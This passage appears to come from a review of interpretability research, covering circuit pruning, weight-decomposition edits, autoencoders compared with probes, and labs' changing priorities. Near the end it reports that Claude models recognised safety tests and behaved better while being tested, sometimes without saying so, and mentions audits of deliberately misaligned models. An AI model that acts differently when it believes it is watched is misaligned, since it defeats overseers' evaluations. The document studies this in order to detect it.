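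Pruned circuits also failed on new inputs. Drori used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the model should choose "him" over "her". Every pruning prompt had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the original model was still right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Many of the 77 circuits that did well on the pruning prompts gave the right pronoun almost no probability on these same-gender prompts.

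The rescaling step is part of the explanation because it enlarges the small signal that remains after pruning. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits needed many more nodes. Fixing the scale improved their performance on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one, so rescaling can't be the whole problem.

These results concern pruning that directly rewards performance on a task. Drori expects graphs that trace influence through a model to be more faithful, but did not test them. Such graphs can also be unfaithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose known, correct mechanism takes several steps. The transcoder could replace those steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs.

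Some earlier researchers also used more than one kind of test. Wang and colleagues checked whether their circuit and the full model responded in the same way to further removals. Gong and colleagues used this test to judge their backup heads. When they removed the name movers, the response of the circuit without backups differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits, and adding the eight heads they had selected reduced the gap to 0.24. The criticism by Bushnaq and colleagues is therefore strongest for circuits that researchers chose by their score under one kind of removal, and weaker for those that also predicted the effects of new removals or worked on new inputs.

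### How much robustness to demand

An adversary can also make a good explanation fail by keeping only the parts whose noise pushes a logit in one direction, as in the earlier example with 1,000 unneeded subcomponents. If each of n parts shifts the logit by ε, this raises the total shift from about ε√n to about εn/2. That makes it √n/2 times the usual noise, or 5 times for 100 parts and 50 times for 10,000. Complete robustness therefore becomes a stricter requirement as the number of parts grows, even if the noise never matters in normal use.

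VPD training limits this by making the adversary reuse its choices on many texts, but that doesn't work for a single prompt. In the pronoun case, Bushnaq and colleagues instead let the adversary control only subcomponents that already had some causal importance on the prompt, and masked the others at random. The adversary still had many subcomponents to choose from, so noise may account for some of the fall below 0.0005. To check, one could reuse the most damaging masks on similar prompts, such as "The queen lost". Equal damage there would mean the six-part explanation is missing something systematic, while damage to only the princess prompt would make noise a more likely cause.

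Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust an explanation must be. The practical standard they suggest, described earlier, depends on which removals researchers are likely to make. For example, someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology needs its behavior on other subjects to stay the same. It matters much less if removing a combination of components that nobody would choose ruins one unrelated sentence. By this standard, the six subcomponents might be enough to show how information about "princess" can reach the pronoun, but not to decide which other parts of the model are safe to remove.

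## Evidence from editing and practical use

An ablation shows that something changes when a component is removed. A stricter test is to predict the result of changing the component deliberately, then make the change. If researchers know what a component reads and writes, they should be able to make the model do something new without affecting the rest of its behaviour.

### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

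Bushnaq and colleagues tried to edit their small model to predict "o" after the first character of any emoticon, so that every face becomes the surprised face ":o". They couldn't simply link ":" to "o", because colons have many other uses, so the edit had to rely on information the model had already computed from the context. They found six subcomponents in the second MLP matrix of layer 2 that activate almost only on the first characters of emoticons, and picked one.

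They kept its reading direction v and replaced its writing direction u:

W′ = W − (u + α û_o) vᵀ

Here û_o is the unembedding vector for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula replaces u vᵀ with −α û_o vᵀ. The minus sign is needed because v · x is negative on emoticons. With α = 3 and v · x = −2, the edited subcomponent writes 6 û_o, which raises the logit of "o". Where v · x is zero, the edit does not change the matrix's output.

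They measured side effects as the average KL divergence between the original and edited models on two sets of tokens:

- **Surrounding:** the 20 tokens before and the 20 after each token on which the subcomponent is causally important.
- **Global:** tokens from the whole dataset on which it is not causally important.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) provided a comparison with the manual edit. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that needs little compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small low-rank matrix added to them. Training rewarded "o" after an emoticon's first character and penalized changes to the predictions on surrounding tokens. Adapters trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects on surrounding tokens than the manual edit but did worse globally. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

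The manual edit needed no training examples of its own, but the decomposition behind it used about 13 billion tokens. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers took the adapters' training examples from places where the subcomponent was important. They measured success only where the subcomponent was active, so an emoticon the subcomponent missed would not have counted against any of the edits.

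Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with them. But this was the first interpretable editing technique they tried, and a writing direction that disturbs layer 3 less might work better. They think such editing is most promising where labelled examples are scarce or where people want to understand the edit.

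### Suppressing German with one number

In a later hackathon project at Goodfire, a researcher used the same decomposition to destroy the model's ability to predict German. The researcher gave selected subcomponents a multiplier, starting at 1, that training could raise or lower, even below zero. Training pushed the loss on German text towards 10.83, the loss from guessing uniformly, and penalized changes to the model's predictions on English text.

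The first version adjusted 16 subcomponents. Most had automated labels about foreign languages in general, and only one had a label about German alone. The researcher then adjusted just that one, in layer 3's value matrix. About four tokens of German were enough to bring the German loss to the level of a uniform guess while raising the English loss by less than 0.1. Rank-1 adapters on all 24 matrices, with about 55,000 trainable numbers, needed 32 tokens, and so did rank-4 adapters.

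The penalty mistakenly covered only English, so nothing in the training objective protected other languages. The rank-1 adapters and the 16-subcomponent version often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well. The single multiplier barely affected French and Spanish but damaged Italian. The subcomponent's activating examples then suggested that it wasn't purely German, so the edit had revealed that its label was too narrow.

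The researcher repeated each setting with nine random seeds and different German passages. Another control was a rank-1 adapter confined to layer 3's value matrix. It needed less German text than adapters spread over the whole model, but it needed more than the single multiplier and still damaged the other languages, so editing the right matrix was not enough. The comparison of training data is less fair because the decomposition had already learned from German text, which the researcher concedes is cheating in a sense. It is also unclear whether a sparse autoencoder could have done as well, since its latents are not parts of the weights and there is no obvious equivalent edit.

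### Removing components in larger models

Cao and colleagues tested weight edits in models of up to 8 billion parameters using ASPD, which ties each weight component to an activation latent. They chose a target latent from a separate autoencoder they had trained on the weight matrix's output. They then estimated which components affected the target most, subtracted between 1 and 50 of them from the weights, and ran the model on a million tokens.

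The localization score is the change in the target latent divided by the change in the other latents. Cao and colleagues divided this score by the score for removing the same number of random components, so a ratio of 1 is no better than random removal. They tested 50 single latents, then 50 sets of up to 50 latents each. The table gives the ratio for single latents first and for sets second.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
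|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 / 2.8 | 2.7 / 1.8 | 6.7 / 11.1 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 3.0 / 2.4 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 2.0 |
| VPD | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.8 |

The ratios for Qwen-3-8B make ASPD's lead look larger than it is. Before dividing by the random baseline, the single-target scores were 0.053 for ASPD, 0.050 for the transcoder and 0.020 for VPD. ASPD and the transcoder were about equally precise, and their ratios differ mainly because random ASPD components scored lower than random transcoder components. VPD is clearly behind in both scores and ratios, although the earlier caveat about its sparsity setting applies here.

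These scores measure changes in another dictionary's latents, not in the text a model produces. A case study in GPT-2 small deals more directly with a known mechanism. In the task with Mary and John, one attention head attends to the repeated name, which helps later heads avoid it. Removing one query component and one key component from the weights greatly reduced this attention.

### What a successful edit shows

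The emoticon edit is good evidence about what the subcomponent reads, but poor evidence about what it originally wrote. The edit discards u, so it would have worked equally well if the researchers had misunderstood u completely. It also doesn't show that the subcomponent is one of the model's own mechanisms. Someone could perhaps get the same result by training a probe p to detect emoticons and adding −α û_o pᵀ to the matrix, with the sign of p chosen to match. Comparing the two edits would help to show whether the decomposition had found anything a probe would miss.

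The German edit shows that this subcomponent can disrupt German, but not that the model's knowledge of German is stored there. A multiplier of zero would have removed the subcomponent, but the best solutions made the multiplier negative, which reversed the subcomponent's output. This suggests that removal alone was not enough. The loss of 10.83 is also probably higher than that of a model that knew no German, which could still guess common tokens and punctuation. The survival of French and Spanish is better evidence of the subcomponent's role, because the label predicted it and the training objective did not reward it.

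Restoring an ability is usually stronger evidence for a proposed mechanism than destroying one, because many kinds of damage can break a model. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement of harmful intent to each question. They traced the fall to latents for harm and refusal that together reduced attention to the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal latent brought accuracy back to 93%. Random damage would be unlikely to do that, since guessing gives 50%. The recovery therefore supports the proposed mechanism, though others may also contribute to the wrong answers.

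### Learned dictionaries against simple baselines

An edit that works can still be a poor choice if a simpler method works better. For detection, the usual alternative is a linear probe, which learns one direction w from labelled examples and classifies an activation x by the value of w · x. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The autoencoders did worse, and the team made fundamental research on them a lower priority.

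Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoders had an advantage in settings where ordinary probes should struggle. Autoencoders did better than the baselines on some individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of baselines did not consistently improve results. They also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, until simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early gains repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong baseline. The researchers did not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

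For steering, researchers fix one latent at a chosen strength α while the model writes. If the latent's normal activation is f_i and its writing direction is d_i, the activation vector becomes

x′ = x + (α − f_i) d_i

In 2025 Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering makes a model include a given concept in its answers. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives 0. Steering with autoencoders scored below several simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than any kind of steering.

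*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that poor choices of latents were partly to blame. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents of Gemma 2 autoencoders to the tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each latent. Steering then came close to the benchmark's LoRA baseline but still did worse than prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches among latents that already seemed likely to affect the output. The result shows that the dictionaries contain some good steering directions, but not that they contain one for every concept a user might choose. The method also needs labelled data, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

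Results for plain neurons are similar. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but better than keyword search. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, a task for which nobody has labelled examples in advance.

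### A worse tool or a wrong description

Losing to a probe does not show that a dictionary describes the model wrongly. If an autoencoder with code f, decoder matrix D and bias b rebuilds x with an error e, then

w · x = (Dᵀw) · f + w · b + w · e

Apart from the error term e, a probe on all the latents can reproduce any probe on the activations. If it does worse in practice, the dictionary may be at fault for leaving useful information in e, or there may be too few labelled examples to fit a weight for each of thousands of latents. Using only a few latents avoids the second problem, but even a perfectly accurate dictionary might have separate latents for weapons, fraud and poison, and none for "harmful intent". A probe trained on the activations to detect harmful intent would then have an advantage, but this would not be evidence about how the model computes.

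The negative results mostly contradict the Google DeepMind team's more specific prediction that a harmful-intent classifier built on a few interpretable latents would generalize better to unfamiliar data. Either the latents weren't the stable concepts they appeared to be, or harmful intent wasn't a simple combination of them.

Researchers can directly test whether a dictionary is correct only when they know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic data from known features and found that three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Because this test compares dictionaries with the known features rather than with a rival tool, it is direct evidence that their descriptions are wrong, at least on this data. In the synthetic test with 128 directions mentioned earlier, recovery ranged from poor to almost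 complete, so recovery depends heavily on the set-up.

The distinction applies in the other direction too. A prompt steers a model better than any latent and explains nothing about its mechanisms.

### Why two laboratories changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. They regretted spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error implied about a dictionary's usefulness. They now wanted to measure progress on "proxy tasks", where success would be evidence of progress towards safer AI.

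The main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, partly because it detected that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a single steering vector for this awareness, which did not require a full account of the model, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, confirm that Google DeepMind moved most of its interpretability effort away from autoencoders after "primarily negative results" on practical tasks. Its researchers helped put probes into the company's defences against misuse. They still released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for others to use.

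Anthropic described a similar shift in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them, but now concentrates more on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The main reasons Lindsey gives are that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text, and that investigators want to know why models have misbehaved. Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text looks more tractable.

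*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one language model describes an activation vector in words and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark in which agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the baselines.

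*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such tools can produce explanations describing thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace an explanation to the part of the activation that led to it. It also warns that judging interpretability only against simple baselines will favour methods that raise scores over those that produce understanding. The first objection is a reason to check these explanations by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their case studies. The second is harder to answer, because researchers can learn something true about a model from a decomposition long before it outperforms a probe on any task.

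### How large a model researchers can decompose

Practical use also depends on scale, and the methods differ enormously in how far they have got by late 2026.

| What researchers studied | Largest model reached | How much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents | GPT-4 (size unpublished) | Activations at one layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished) | All MLP layers |
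| VPD subcomponents | 67 million parameters | All 24 attention and MLP matrices |
| ASPD components | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | All 72 attention and MLP matrices |
| ASPD components | Qwen-3-8B | One matrix |
| The model's own neurons | Kimi K3, trillions of parameters | Audits of neurons |

The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries cover open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Nanda and colleagues write that autoencoders still worked when researchers scaled them to frontier models, so model size is no longer the main obstacle to building dictionaries of activations.

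Scale is still a limitation for decomposing weights. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in Qwen-3-8B, which has about 17 million weights, or 0.2% of the model. VPD's 24 matrices have 28 million. Cao and colleagues' decomposition of GPT-2 small covers about 85 million weights, but it doesn't impose VPD's requirements on the sum of the parts and their removal. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that applying VPD to larger models will require better adversaries, better importance networks and more efficient code.

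Neurons can be studied in the largest models because they don't have to be extracted. Cammarata reports that neurons in models such as Kimi K3 look about as interpretable as those in Qwen3-32B, but leaves the details to a companion paper.
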